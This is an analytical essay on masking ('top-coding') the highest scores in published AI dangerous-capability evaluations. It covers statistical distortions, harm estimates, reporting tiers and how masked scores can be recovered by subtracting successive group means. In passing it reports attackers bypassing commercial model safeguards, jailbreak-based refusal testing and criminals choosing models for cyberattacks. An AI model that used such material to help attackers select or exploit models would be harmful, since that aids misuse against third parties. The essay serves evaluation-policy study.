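A straight line fitted to the true scores rises by 8.8 points per quarter. Replacing the hidden scores with their mean lowers the slope to 8.4, and plain top-coding lowers it to 5.9. The slope weights each score by how far its quarter is from the middle of the period, so it depends on the order of scores within the hidden group. The hidden scores were still rising, so replacing them with a constant makes the line less steep.

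An analyst who understands the masking can estimate the slope slightly better by treating the three hidden models as one observation of 80 at quarter 9, their average date, with three times the usual weight. The estimate is then 8.6.

The fitted line looks good partly because seven of the ten scores are visible. Masking distorts the recent pace of improvement much more. The last three true scores rise by 14, 12 and 18 points over the previous quarter, while the masked scores jump by 28 points and then stay the same for two quarters. Someone who looked only at the end of the table would conclude that progress had stopped, just as the developer's newest model approached a perfect score. This would be a particularly bad time to make that mistake, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities models need for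 AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

The table also makes group means look better than they would be in practice, because it assumes that the developer publishes everything at once rather than with each model. In quarter 8 only one model is above the cut-off, so the group mean would reveal its exact score, 66. If the developer follows the Census Bureau's minimum of three records, it can publish only "above 60" until quarter 10. Readers would then have plain top-coding for half a year, when the scores were most important.

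After that, every new model above the cut-off changes the mean. If an eleventh model scored 100, the group mean would rise to 85, and the three older models would each appear to have improved by five points, although nobody had retested them. The developer could avoid this by fixing the old means and starting a new group, but it would then have to wait for three more models.

Trends in real evaluation results are already estimated from few models. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models after adding and revising tasks. The estimated time horizons of two older versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while that of GPT-5 rose by 55%. For models since 2023, the estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131. Changing a few scores at either end of a short series can noticeably change the estimated trend, and top-coding changes several scores at the recent end.

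### From scores to expected harm

The average is the right statistic if harm is proportional to the score, so that going from 20% to 30% on the benchmark adds as much expected harm as going from 80% to 90%. In that case, a group's mean score also gives the correct average harm.

There are good reasons to doubt that harm works this way. Suppose an attacker must complete all four stages of an attack, and the model's chance of success at each stage equals its benchmark score. The chance of completing the attack is then the score to the fourth power. This assumption is crude, since the stages of a real attack differ in difficulty and an attacker may be able to retry, but it shows how quickly harm could rise near the top of the scale.

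The three hidden models would have success rates of 0.190, 0.370 and 0.849, with an average of 0.470. A reader of the masked table would calculate 0.8⁴, or 0.410, which is about 13% too low. Plain top-coding would give 0.130, so using the group mean removes about four-fifths of the error. For the newest model alone, the reader would still estimate 0.410, but the true rate would be 0.849.

The gap in the average is an example of Jensen's inequality. For a convex function f, meaning one whose graph bends upwards, and any set of scores x,

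average of f(x) ≥ f(average of x).

The two sides are equal if the scores are all the same or the function is a straight line over their range. If the graph bends downwards, the inequality reverses, and harm calculated from a group mean is too high. The graph could bend downwards if a moderately capable model already gives attackers most of the help they need.

A publisher could correct most of the error by releasing the group's variance along with its mean. For a smooth function, the average harm is approximately

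f(m) + ½ f″(m) × variance,

where m is the group mean and f″, the second derivative, measures how sharply the graph bends. With scores written as fractions, the variance is 0.0152 and the formula gives 0.468, compared with the true 0.470. Burkhauser and colleagues released variances for top-coded incomes so that researchers could make better estimates from the public data. With only three models in a group, a publisher would have to consider how much the additional figure gives away.

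Analysts who estimate AI risk often relate scores to risk in steps instead of with a smooth curve. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) has experts estimate each part of a risk model at five levels of capability, each represented by a benchmark task. Suppose experts put the chance of a successful attack at 5% for models that score below 70, 10% for those between 70 and 90, and 40% for those above 90. Using their true scores, the three hidden models average about 18%. If the group mean replaces each score, all three fall in the middle band, and the average is 10%. With different boundaries, the masked estimate could be too high instead.

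Top-coding would harm some risk estimates less than others. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) treats capabilities as indicators of risk rather than measures of it. In its pilot study, experts used results from Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, to estimate probabilities. In the paper's example, an expert learns that a model can solve a particular task and raises the estimated chance of success at creating malware. If the publisher top-coded success rates task by task, the expert could still learn from the label "above 50%" that the model can solve the task. The expert would learn less from a top-coded overall score.

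Even when harm is proportional to the score, a group mean gives the right total only if each model counts equally. The newest model may have far more users than the older ones. If it accounts for 80% of the use of the three hidden models, and the others for 10% each, the mean score weighted by use is 91, compared with an unweighted mean of 80. The publisher could release a weighted mean, as the Census Bureau did, but it would have to know in advance how readers wanted to weight the models.

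### Averages on different scales

A group mean preserves the average only on the scale the publisher used to calculate it. Suppose a publisher hides two task lengths, 4 hours and 16 hours. Their arithmetic mean is 10 hours, and their geometric mean, the square root of 4 × 16, is 8 hours. The geometric mean treats each doubling as an equal step, so 8 hours is halfway between 4 and 16.

METR uses geometric means to combine the times that different people take on the same task, and its model of success also works with the logarithm of task length. In METR's model, the chance of success on a task of length t is

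p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Take a model with a horizon of eight hours and β equal to 1. It succeeds on two-thirds of four-hour tasks and one-third of 16-hour tasks, which is half on average. If the publisher labels both tasks "10 hours", an analyst who sees a 50% success rate will conclude that the horizon is 10 hours, an overestimate of 25%. Releasing the geometric mean would have given the right answer. Anyone who wanted the total number of hours, however, would then get 16 instead of 20.

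It is also uncertain whether each doubling of a time horizon is an equal improvement. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. Increasing a horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A publisher has to decide what counts as an equal improvement before choosing a mean, and researchers are still working that out.

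Percentages have the same problem. An increase from 78% to 96% is 18 points, but it also cuts the failure rate from 22% to 4%. Many statistical models use log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, which gives more weight to changes near 100%. If the publisher averaged the three hidden scores in log-odds and converted the result back to a percentage, the group's centre would be about 85% instead of 80%.

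### Filling in the hidden scores

Economists have long tried to correct top-coded data by guessing the hidden values. *Measuring wage inequality under right censoring* (2020) describes the usual options, which include dropping the top-coded records, multiplying them by a fixed number, and fitting a Pareto distribution. Common multipliers for the CPS were between 1.3 and 1.5. Multiplying the cut-off of 60 by 1.4 gives 84, which is close to the true mean of 80, but a reader who saw only the visible scores would have no basis for choosing 1.4. Burkhauser and colleagues found that this multiplier was much too low for the CPS after 1994, when researchers would have needed about 2.

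The Pareto distribution offers a way to calculate the multiplier. If values above some point follow it, the share of them above any higher level y falls in proportion to y^(−α), where α is the shape parameter. A smaller α means a heavier tail, with more extreme values. As Armour and colleagues explain, the mean of all values above y is then

M(y) = y × α / (α − 1),

provided that α is greater than 1. With α equal to 3, the mean above any level is 1.5 times that level.

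The analyst has to estimate α, and treating top-coded values as real ones makes the estimate too high, as *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents across Time and Space* (2020) notes, so the tail looks thinner than it is. Armour and colleagues used a formula that allows for the hidden values. The analyst chooses a lower limit L above which the data should follow the Pareto distribution. If M records lie between L and the cut-off c, and T records are hidden above c, then

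α = M / [sum of ln(xᵢ/L) over the M visible records + T × ln(c/L)].

Each visible record contributes its exact value, and each hidden record contributes only the fact that it is above the cut-off.

With the ten models and L set at 40, there are two visible records, 44 and 52, and three hidden ones. The formula gives α = 1.27 and an estimated mean of 282% for the hidden scores. With L at 30, the estimated mean is 334%. With L at 20, α falls below 1 and the estimated mean is infinite. The Pareto distribution is a poor choice here because it has no upper limit, while a benchmark score can't exceed 100%.

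Time horizons have no fixed maximum, so a Pareto distribution is possible, but there are too few models to fit one well. In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) suggest a rule of thumb of at least 50 observations to estimate the shape reliably. In the notation used here, the standard error of α is about α/√n, where n is the number of observations in the tail. Suppose an analyst has ten fully visible time horizons above some level and estimates that α is 2. One standard error either way gives a range from 1.37 to 2.63, so the estimated mean above a cut-off of ten hours would range from 16 to 37 hours. With 50 observations, it would range from 18 to 24 hours.

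Those ranges assume that the Pareto distribution is correct, which is also hard to establish with few records. Clauset and colleagues drew 100 values from each of three distributions, only one of which was a power law, as the Pareto is. All three looked roughly straight on the usual graph, though many researchers had taken a straight line as the sign of a power law. In a deliberately difficult test, their method for finding where a power law begins needed about 1,000 observations in the tail.

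Armour and colleagues succeeded in correcting top-coded incomes because they had the internal CPS file. They had to assume a Pareto distribution for only the top 1% of earners, while analysts with the public file had to assume it for as much as the top 20%. They used the distribution only for incomes that the internal file itself had capped. For each year before 1993, their corrected estimates of mean earnings for the top 5% were 7–14% higher than estimates based on group means from the internal file. Outsiders working from a masked evaluation table would have neither the internal results nor a large sample.

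If the publisher releases the group mean, the analyst needs the distribution only to spread the hidden scores around it. With a mean of 80 and a cut-off of 60, α must be 4. This improves the estimated exceedance rates. The fitted curve puts about 16% of all models at 70 or above and 6% at 90 or above, compared with the true 20% and 10%. But it also puts about one in eight of the hidden scores above 100% and gives a within-group variance of 800 instead of 152.

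Burkhauser and colleagues found the same problem in the CPS. Pareto distributions fitted to the group means greatly overstated the variance of earnings, and in many years the error was larger than if everyone had been given the mean. They solved this with the Stoppa distribution, whose extra parameter lets it match a known variance as well as a known mean. Multiple imputation from this distribution closely matched the internal data, but it again required the publisher to release another statistic.

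More suitable curves exist for test results, but choosing between them is difficult even when every result is available. METR fitted several reasonable curves to its data for Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon of any model it had measured by March 2026, and the estimates of that horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the estimate fell from about 12 hours to seven, mostly because of a few tasks where the model had done very well. Someone trying to reconstruct hidden results would face this uncertainty in addition to the uncertainty caused by masking.

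### Ranges instead of estimates

An analyst can avoid guessing by calculating every answer consistent with the published table. Banks, Glinnan and Komarova (2025) develop this approach for inequality measures in *Bounds on inequality with incomplete data*. They object that replacing an interval with a single value gives an estimate that looks precise because of the rule used to fill the gap. In data on the savings of older people in England, the Gini coefficient for one measure of savings could have been anywhere from 0.714 to 0.792. The answers from several standard methods of filling in the data spanned only about a third of that width. More data of the same kind wouldn't remove this uncertainty, because each new value's position within its interval would also be unknown.

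For the ten models, the analyst knows that the three hidden scores are between 60 and 100 and average 80. The possible values are as follows.

| Statistic | True value | Lowest possible | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| Variance | 663.4 | 617.8 | 697.8 |
| Maximum | 96 | 80 | 100 |
| Share scoring at least 70 | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Share scoring at least 90 | 10% | 0% | 10% |
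| Fitted rise per quarter | 8.8 | 7.9 | 8.9 |
| Mean harm, top three models | 0.470 | 0.410 | 0.513 |

Some of these ranges are narrow enough to be useful, largely because the group mean is known. Without it, the mean of all ten models could be anything from 40 to 52. Banks and colleagues found a similar improvement in historical US income tables, whose bounds narrowed substantially from 1964, when the tables began to include group means and finer income brackets.

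The table also confirms that using the group mean gives the lowest possible value for the variance, the maximum and, if harm is convex, the average harm, so a cautious reader should treat those figures as minimums. The newest model's score could still be anywhere between just over 60 and 100, which on the four-stage assumption means a chance of success between 13% and 100%.

### Forecasts that need the highest values

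Some methods of estimating risk use only the extreme results, so top-coding removes the data they need. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict failures too rare to appear in testing. For example, a developer might see no harmful answers to a thousand test requests for dangerous information, then release the model to users who send billions of requests.

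Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each test request, the probability that the model will give a harmful answer, which they call the elicitation probability. It may be well below 1%, but it differs between requests, and much of the risk comes from the few requests where it is highest. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that these points should often lie close to a straight line. Extending the line gives a forecast for much larger numbers of requests.

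Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 1%. On the scale that Jones and colleagues use, extending a straight line through these two points predicts about 5% for the worst request in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. The forecast depends on how quickly the probabilities rise among the worst requests. If a publisher replaced the ten highest values with their mean, those values would be identical and would no longer show the rise needed for the forecast.

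Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. They made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 requests and compared them with results from 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast for the worst request was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time.

They also tried a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores using their mean and standard deviation. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and its underestimates tended to be larger than those of the method based on extremes. When predicting how often requests would exceed a set probability, it was typically off by a factor of more than a thousand, compared with about six or seven for the other method. So even when no scores are masked, good information about typical requests is a poor substitute for information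 about the worst ones.

The method bases its forecast on only ten values, so the result can change with the particular requests in the test. Jones and colleagues also assume that users will send the same kinds of requests as the testers, whereas real attackers adapt. A developer could still use the method internally with unmasked data, but top-coding would prevent outsiders from checking the developer's forecast or making their own.

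Top-coding would distort a related figure less, the chance of at least one harmful answer from a fixed set of requests, each sent once. This chance is 1 minus the product of (1 − p) across the requests. When the probabilities are small and their sum is well below 1, it is close to their sum, and a group mean preserves that sum. However, the figure covers only the requests that the evaluators tested, not the larger number that users will send.

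### Showing that a capability is absent

Developers also publish results to show that a model can't do something dangerous. These results are low, so top-coding would seem irrelevant to them. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi explain what such a claim requires in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference. The evaluator chooses a worrying success rate, p₀, runs n independent trials, and counts the successes, k. The capability counts as absent only if k or fewer successes would be very unlikely at a true success rate of p₀ or higher.

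A model with a true success rate of p₀ would fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p₀)^n. To bring this below 5%, an evaluator needs 59 failures in a row when p₀ is 5%, and 299 when p₀ is 1%. Testing several capabilities requires more trials, because each additional test is another chance to be wrongly reassured. With ten capabilities, the simplest correction used by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi raises the requirement from 299 trials to 528. They also describe a way to stop testing early that saves up to 40% of trials on average when the capability is absent. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited reports of missing capabilities had too few trials to support the policy claims that accompanied them.

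Readers can check whether a model's true success rate is below p₀ only if they have the number of trials (n) and successes (k) for each capability. Top-coding doesn't change either number as long as the cut-off is well above p₀. But for the most dangerous capabilities, a cautious publisher might want to mask every task on which the model succeeded at all. Suppose p₀ is 5% and the model succeeds once in 200 trials on one task and 15 times in 200 on another. Only the first result is strong evidence that the true rate is below 5%. If the publisher replaces both results with their mean, each becomes eight successes in 200, or 4%, which is too close to 5% to support a claim that either capability is absent.

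A claim about a whole category of tasks is harder to support. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski) studies when results from a limited set of tests can guarantee performance across several environments at once. Such a guarantee has to hold even in the environment where the model is most dangerous. An average over environments can look safe while the result in one of them is well above the limit, so readers would need the separate results that a group mean replaces.

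## What a published score gives to someone planning misuse

Top-coding can hinder misuse only if knowing the exact score lets an attacker do something they couldn't do knowing only that it is above the cut-off.

### Information hazards and attention hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or helps someone cause it. It classifies these hazards partly by the form the information takes. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a blueprint for a nuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be enough for a well-prepared person to work out the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards ideas or data that are already public.

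Attention hazards exist because attackers have to search among countless ways to do harm, and anyone who narrows the list makes that search easier. Bostrom's example is a country whose public debate about defence concentrates on viruses, which may suggest to its enemies that viruses are a promising weapon. Secrecy can have the same effect, because an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that the idea is valuable. In the 1980s, *Spycatcher* became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it, though Bostrom considers the book rather dull.

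A test score can be an idea hazard if it shows that something is possible, and an attention hazard if it draws people to a particular model or task. It is not a data hazard, because it contains no technical details that someone could use to build something harmful.

### What each layer of a report adds

If a developer announces that an unnamed model scored 96% on a set of cyberattack tasks, readers learn that AI can do these tasks, which is useful to an attacker who doubted it. They would learn much the same from a group mean of 80% or a report of "above 60%".

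A model's name can help attackers who can get access to the model, even if they don't know its score. Top-coding would hide the score but leave the name in the table. AISI explained in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that it had until then shared its results mainly with government and AI companies. That first trends report, from December 2025, gave aggregated results from tests of more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). In 2026 AISI published an account of its cyber tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it called one of the strongest models it had tested. Someone looking for a capable model could act on that description alone.

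Results for the separate stages of a harmful task are more useful still, because they show where an attacker needs an expert. Suppose a model succeeds at the four stages of a task 95%, 90%, 85% and 30% of the time. An attacker could rely on the model for the first three and look for an expert to help with the fourth. If the publisher top-coded these results at 60%, replacing each score above that threshold with the mean of those scores, the table would show 90%, 90%, 90% and 30%, and the attacker would make the same plan. To hide which stages the model can handle, the publisher would have to merge the stages or leave their results out.

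Test questions and elicitation methods can directly improve an attacker's tools. Developers of other models could train them on a set of dangerous questions and answers. Prompts and training techniques that work on one model may also work on similar ones. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a page from when the organisation was called ARC Evals, acknowledges that publishing the organisation's methods in full could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. Transcripts can reveal all of this at once, and top-coding does not alter them.

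### The case for masking

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) is an early account of these hazards. Its co-authors included staff from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper urged developers to test for dangerous capabilities and report the results, but it also listed four things that could spread those capabilities: results, test datasets, elicitation techniques and the models that researchers train for such tests.

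A test could demonstrate a new offensive technology, and publishing the result might encourage investment in weapons programmes, cyberattacks or the digital repression of citizens. Shevlane and colleagues recall the remark that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible. They ask evaluators to be cautious about sharing such results, but don't propose a way of masking them.

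Top-coding protects a secret of this kind poorly, because a group mean of 80% also shows that the thing is possible. A better argument for top-coding is that attackers may care how reliable a model is. In the four-stage attack example, a model that scores 80% has a 41% chance of success, and one that scores 96% has an 85% chance. A group that can afford only one attempt might go ahead with the second model but not the first.

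Exact scores could also help an attacker choose between models. In the table of ten invented models, anyone who saw the three highest scores, 66%, 78% and 96%, would choose the model with 96%. If all three appeared as 80%, an attacker choosing among them at random would complete the four-stage attack 47% of the time on average, instead of 85%. This reduction depends on the attacker choosing at random, but most people would guess that the newest model was the best, which is true in this table.

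The argument that a published score helps someone planning misuse is probably stronger in biology than in cybersecurity. A hacker can run a program to see whether it works, but someone with no training in biology can't easily tell good laboratory advice from bad. A credible evaluator's score could save that person a lot of wasted effort, or give them the confidence to start.

### The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers

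The most detailed guidance on what to publish is also about biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* (March 2025) sorts the contents of an evaluation report into three tiers. The forum based the tiers on discussions among experts and describes them as the preliminary thinking of its member companies. The general principle is to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that doing so won't create information or attention hazards.

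| Tier | Who receives the information | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | The research question and area of biology; the general method; full methods and results for public benchmarks; the participants' backgrounds; the study's limitations; the models tested\*; sample tasks\*; the method of analysis\*; the main findings\* |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Complete threat models\*; the detailed method; detailed interpretation of the results\*; information about elicitation\* |
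| 3 | Those responsible for protecting the model, such as its developer and, where appropriate, government agencies | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

An asterisk marks information that may belong in a different tier depending on the results.

Scores are in the public tier. The forum recommends that reports include the model's accuracy on benchmarks, human scores for comparison where people took part, and the general level of risk before and after safeguards. It also asks for one sample question from each benchmark, with any hazardous detail, such as the name of a virus, removed.

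Most of what the forum keeps from the public concerns method. It reserves complete threat models, which describe how someone might cause harm, for trusted networks, and recommends even more secrecy for the most severe threats. Only people who need to act on a specific vulnerability should receive its details, though evaluators may share them more widely once the developer has fixed the problem or after a set period, such as 12 months. Many experts wanted developers to publish their elicitation techniques, but experts disagreed too much for the forum to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests that developers could publish the number of hours they spent on elicitation or the general principles they followed.

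The forum wants reports to name the models tested, but without drawing undue attention to especially vulnerable ones. For example, it says reports should avoid singling out models that are particularly good at producing harmful information and have inadequate safeguards. It would still name a model that is already public, because outside security experts could then help reduce the danger. But it also advises against publishing that a particular model has an exploitable vulnerability if this could significantly increase biological risk. The two recommendations conflict when a public model has such a vulnerability and the developer hasn't yet fixed it.

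The rule closest to top-coding applies when results indicate that a model has crossed a capability threshold. Researchers may then choose to keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only general conclusions, such as the overall risk level. Some experts also want more openness than usual when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A developer that followed both recommendations would publish a lot about weak models and little about strong ones, just as a top-coded income file omits the exact values of the highest incomes.

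This rule could offer more protection than top-coding and leave the public with less information. It allows researchers to withhold tasks and methods, which are more useful to an attacker than a score. But it doesn't require them to publish a group mean or anything else from which readers could calculate an average.

The rule is optional, and evaluators have often published exact scores for models above a threshold. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" in biology, and SecureBio still published the model's score on the virology test. The forum's tiers don't cover cybersecurity, but OpenAI published an exact score there too. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical cyber threshold and reported that the model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Top-coding at any cut-off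 below 100% would have hidden that score.

### The case against masking

Critics of masking can argue that the danger comes mostly from access to a model and knowledge of how to use it. Some evidence from cybercrime supports this view. The security firm ReliaQuest studied dark-web forums and found that criminals weigh a model's capability against its reliability, its cost and how much control they have over it. Transmit Security argues that convenience often matters more to criminals than benchmark performance, citing CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. However, mentions are weak evidence of use, and ChatGPT may simply be the best-known name.

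The underground market also suggests that criminals are willing to pay for access. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives Xanthorox AI, offered on dark-web forums, as an example of a specialised model built for attacks. According to Google, its operators claimed it was independent, but it relied on commercial models whose safeguards they had bypassed. Lawfare describes a report on a single hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies with partly automated attacks. Both were leading models from well-known companies, so the hacker had little need for published scores to find them.

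Attackers can also test a released model themselves. Suppose two models really succeed at 66% and 96% of tasks, but the published table lists 80% for both. Given ten similar tasks, the stronger model would solve at least nine of them 94% of the time, and the weaker one only about 10% of the time, so a short trial would usually be enough to tell them apart. Published scores still have some value to an attacker, because a company may notice openly harmful test requests and restrict the account.

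Government evaluators have not treated scores as the main thing to hide. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) in a series by members of an international AI evaluation network, recommends openness by default. It suggests evaluators consider withholding datasets with safety-critical content, insights from adversarial testing, and test questions that could end up in a model's training data. It also recommends reporting scores more precisely, including confidence intervals in almost all cases. For example, if a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, the report should also give a range of 74% to 89%.

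Defenders need these results too, and often can't produce them. A health ministry or a hospital's IT department is unlikely to have the safeguard-free model that evaluators test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough reporting helps governments avoid both too much and too little caution, and gives people time to prepare safeguards and defensive technology. If the difference between a 41% and an 85% chance of success matters to an attacker, it also matters to the people deciding how much to spend on defence. The STREAM standard calls for statistics such as the mean and the maximum, and top-coding would hide the maximum.

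### Christiano's argument for sharing results

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Shevlane's co-authors, argued more broadly for openness in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023). ARC Evals asked him to write it, but the views are his own.

Christiano argues mainly that people take too few precautions when they underestimate AI. Developers decide how well to protect a model partly by estimating what someone could do with a stolen copy. Governments are more likely to act when they have evidence of dangerous capabilities. He believes a realistic improvement in public understanding could reduce the risk from AI by tens of percent.

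He worries most that published results could speed up AI progress by attracting investment or showing researchers what to improve. He expects this effect to be fairly small because the people driving progress already know the models well from using them, so published results mostly inform everyone else. Companies were also already investing so heavily that extra enthusiasm would have less and less effect. His "wild guess" is that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times larger than the harm from faster progress.

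Christiano favored sharing much more than scores. ARC Evals had just described its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without publishing transcripts or details of the AI agents it had built for the tests. He thought ARC Evals should eventually be considerably more open about such material.

His estimate can't settle whether to mask results to prevent misuse, because he was writing mostly about AI systems taking control from humans, and speeding up AI research in general is a different harm from helping one terrorist choose a model. His point about who learns most from published results still applies. A criminal who uses a model every day would learn less from its score than an official who has never tried it. The exception is someone who hasn't considered using AI for an attack and decides to after reading about a high score.

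One reader of the post argued that the risk depends on what people would have done anyway. Testing an agent that users are about to build adds little danger, but building a better one than they would have tried might add a lot. Another pointed out that an evaluation could unexpectedly lead to a large improvement in AI, and that evaluators should be ready to reconsider what they share if that happens. Readers also raised the opposite concern, that too much secrecy could leave safety researchers unprepared for new developments.

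One reader worried that developers would compete for the highest score on tests of dangerous capabilities, and suggested publishing only the best result on each task, without naming the model. ARC Evals replied that it had done something similar by reporting how many agents completed each task. Top-coding does almost the reverse, since it keeps the name and hides the highest score. Hiding the name makes more sense if the aim is to avoid directing attackers to a particular model, although people may be able to guess the name when only a few leading models exist.

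### Open-weight, public, restricted and unreleased models

How much misuse top-coding can prevent depends on who can use the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, where the developer can't monitor them. They can also test it and publish the score. According to *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, MITRE, a US research organisation, published a score for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which answered more than 90% of questions correctly on a test of offensive cyber knowledge. MITRE could have done this even if DeepSeek had top-coded its own results.

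Hiding scores might slow an attacker who is choosing between many little-known open-weight models. That choice matters more now because these models are approaching the cyber abilities of the leading companies' models, as Axios reported in *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026). But developers often can't reverse an open-weight release, which is why McCaslin and colleagues consider detailed reporting especially important. Hiding scores would therefore do little to stop attackers and would leave defenders less prepared.

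An attacker using a public model with safeguards has to get past them before they can use the capability that the score measures. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, added classifiers that look for misuse, and made refusals stricter for users it considers high-risk. Knowing that the model scored 96%, rather than only that it scored "above 60%", does not help an attacker bypass these safeguards, though it may persuade them to keep trying.

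A model's refusal rate for harmful requests may be more useful to someone planning misuse than its capability score. In cyber tests that used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safeguards), OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and the older GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. An attacker could use these figures to look for the easier target. Low refusal rates are the sensitive ones, so top-coding high capability scores would not hide them.

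OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then, through a programme called Daybreak Blue, to more people working on defence. To use these abilities without approval, an outsider would have to deceive the company, take over an approved user's account or steal the model. A very high score might convince them that this was worth the effort, but so might the restriction itself, since OpenAI had said it was limiting access because of the model's hacking ability. Hiding the exact score would only make it harder for them to judge how much effort the model was worth. Defenders outside the programme would lose more from this, because they can't test those abilities themselves.

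Attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. Secrecy is most useful at this stage, because a result may be the first evidence that something is possible and may show thieves which company to target. But top-coding is a poor way to keep that secret. A label of "above 60%" could reveal the breakthrough, and if only one model is above the cut-off, the mean for the group above it is that model's exact score. Delaying publication or omitting the result would protect the secret better. OpenAI published Astra's ExploitBench score two days before the model's release, so waiting until release would have kept the score secret for little extra time.

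### Hiding results from competitors

Developers may also want to hide results from each other. Bostrom separates the risk that information strengthens an enemy from the risk that it strengthens a competitor, who may intend no harm. A high score on a dangerous-capability test often means the model is good at many other things, so publishing it can reveal a company's commercial progress.

Shevlane and colleagues treat this as a safety problem too, because a developer that learns of a competitor's strong results might rush its own release and spend less time on safety. In one option they describe, developers would tell each other only that a model has passed certain thresholds, and would wait until deployment to reveal more. They could set the thresholds high to avoid sharing detailed results. This closely resembles plain top-coding, but its purpose is to reduce competitive pressure.

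A score can help competitors plan mostly before a model's release, because afterwards they can run their own tests. Attackers can't use the model until it is released, so hiding the score from them matters more after release. A developer that hides scores before release and publishes them afterwards is therefore probably more worried about competition than about misuse, unless it fears theft of the model or thinks the result would reveal that something new is possible.

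Who else receives the hidden results is also evidence of why a developer hides them. Some developers have signed a voluntary agreement, described in the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and concerning capabilities. If a developer shares a score with its competitors but not with the public, commercial secrecy is unlikely to be the reason. Fear of misuse is a less convincing reason if the developer withholds the score from governments too.

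## How masked scores can be worked out

Top-coding protects a score only while readers can't work it out. This is much harder to ensure for AI models than for survey respondents, because few models score above any high cut-off, the table names them, and the companies that made them already know their own scores. The Census Bureau, by contrast, averaged the incomes of hundreds of anonymous people.

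### Subtracting one release from the next

In the table of ten invented models, the three hidden scores have a mean of 80%. If the publisher had released the group mean from the start and updated it with each new model, readers could have worked out each hidden score. They would multiply each mean by the number of models above the cut-off to get a total, then subtract the previous total to get the new model's score.

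| Quarter | Models above the cut-off | Published mean (%) | Total | Newest model's score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
| 9 | 2 | 72 | 144 | 144 − 66 = 78 |
| 10 | 3 | 80 | 240 | 240 − 144 = 96 |

The group mean hides nothing here. If mₙ is the mean of n models and mₙ₋₁ was the mean before the newest one joined, the newest score is

xₙ = n × mₙ − (n − 1) × mₙ₋₁.

A minimum of three models per group protects only the first three scores. The publisher would show "above 60" until quarter 10 and then a mean of 80%, from which readers couldn't work out the individual scores. But if an eleventh model scored 100%, the mean would rise to 85% across four scores. Although both means satisfy the minimum, readers could use them to calculate the new score, since 4 × 85 − 3 × 80 = 100.

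Rounding the published means makes masked scores harder to work out. If the publisher rounds each mean to the nearest whole point, the calculation for the eleventh model could be wrong by up to 3.5 points, because multiplying the means also multiplies the rounding errors. With rounding to the nearest five points, that model's score could be anywhere from 82.5% to 100%. The average of all eleven models would then be off by less than a point, which is a small error for readers who only want the average.

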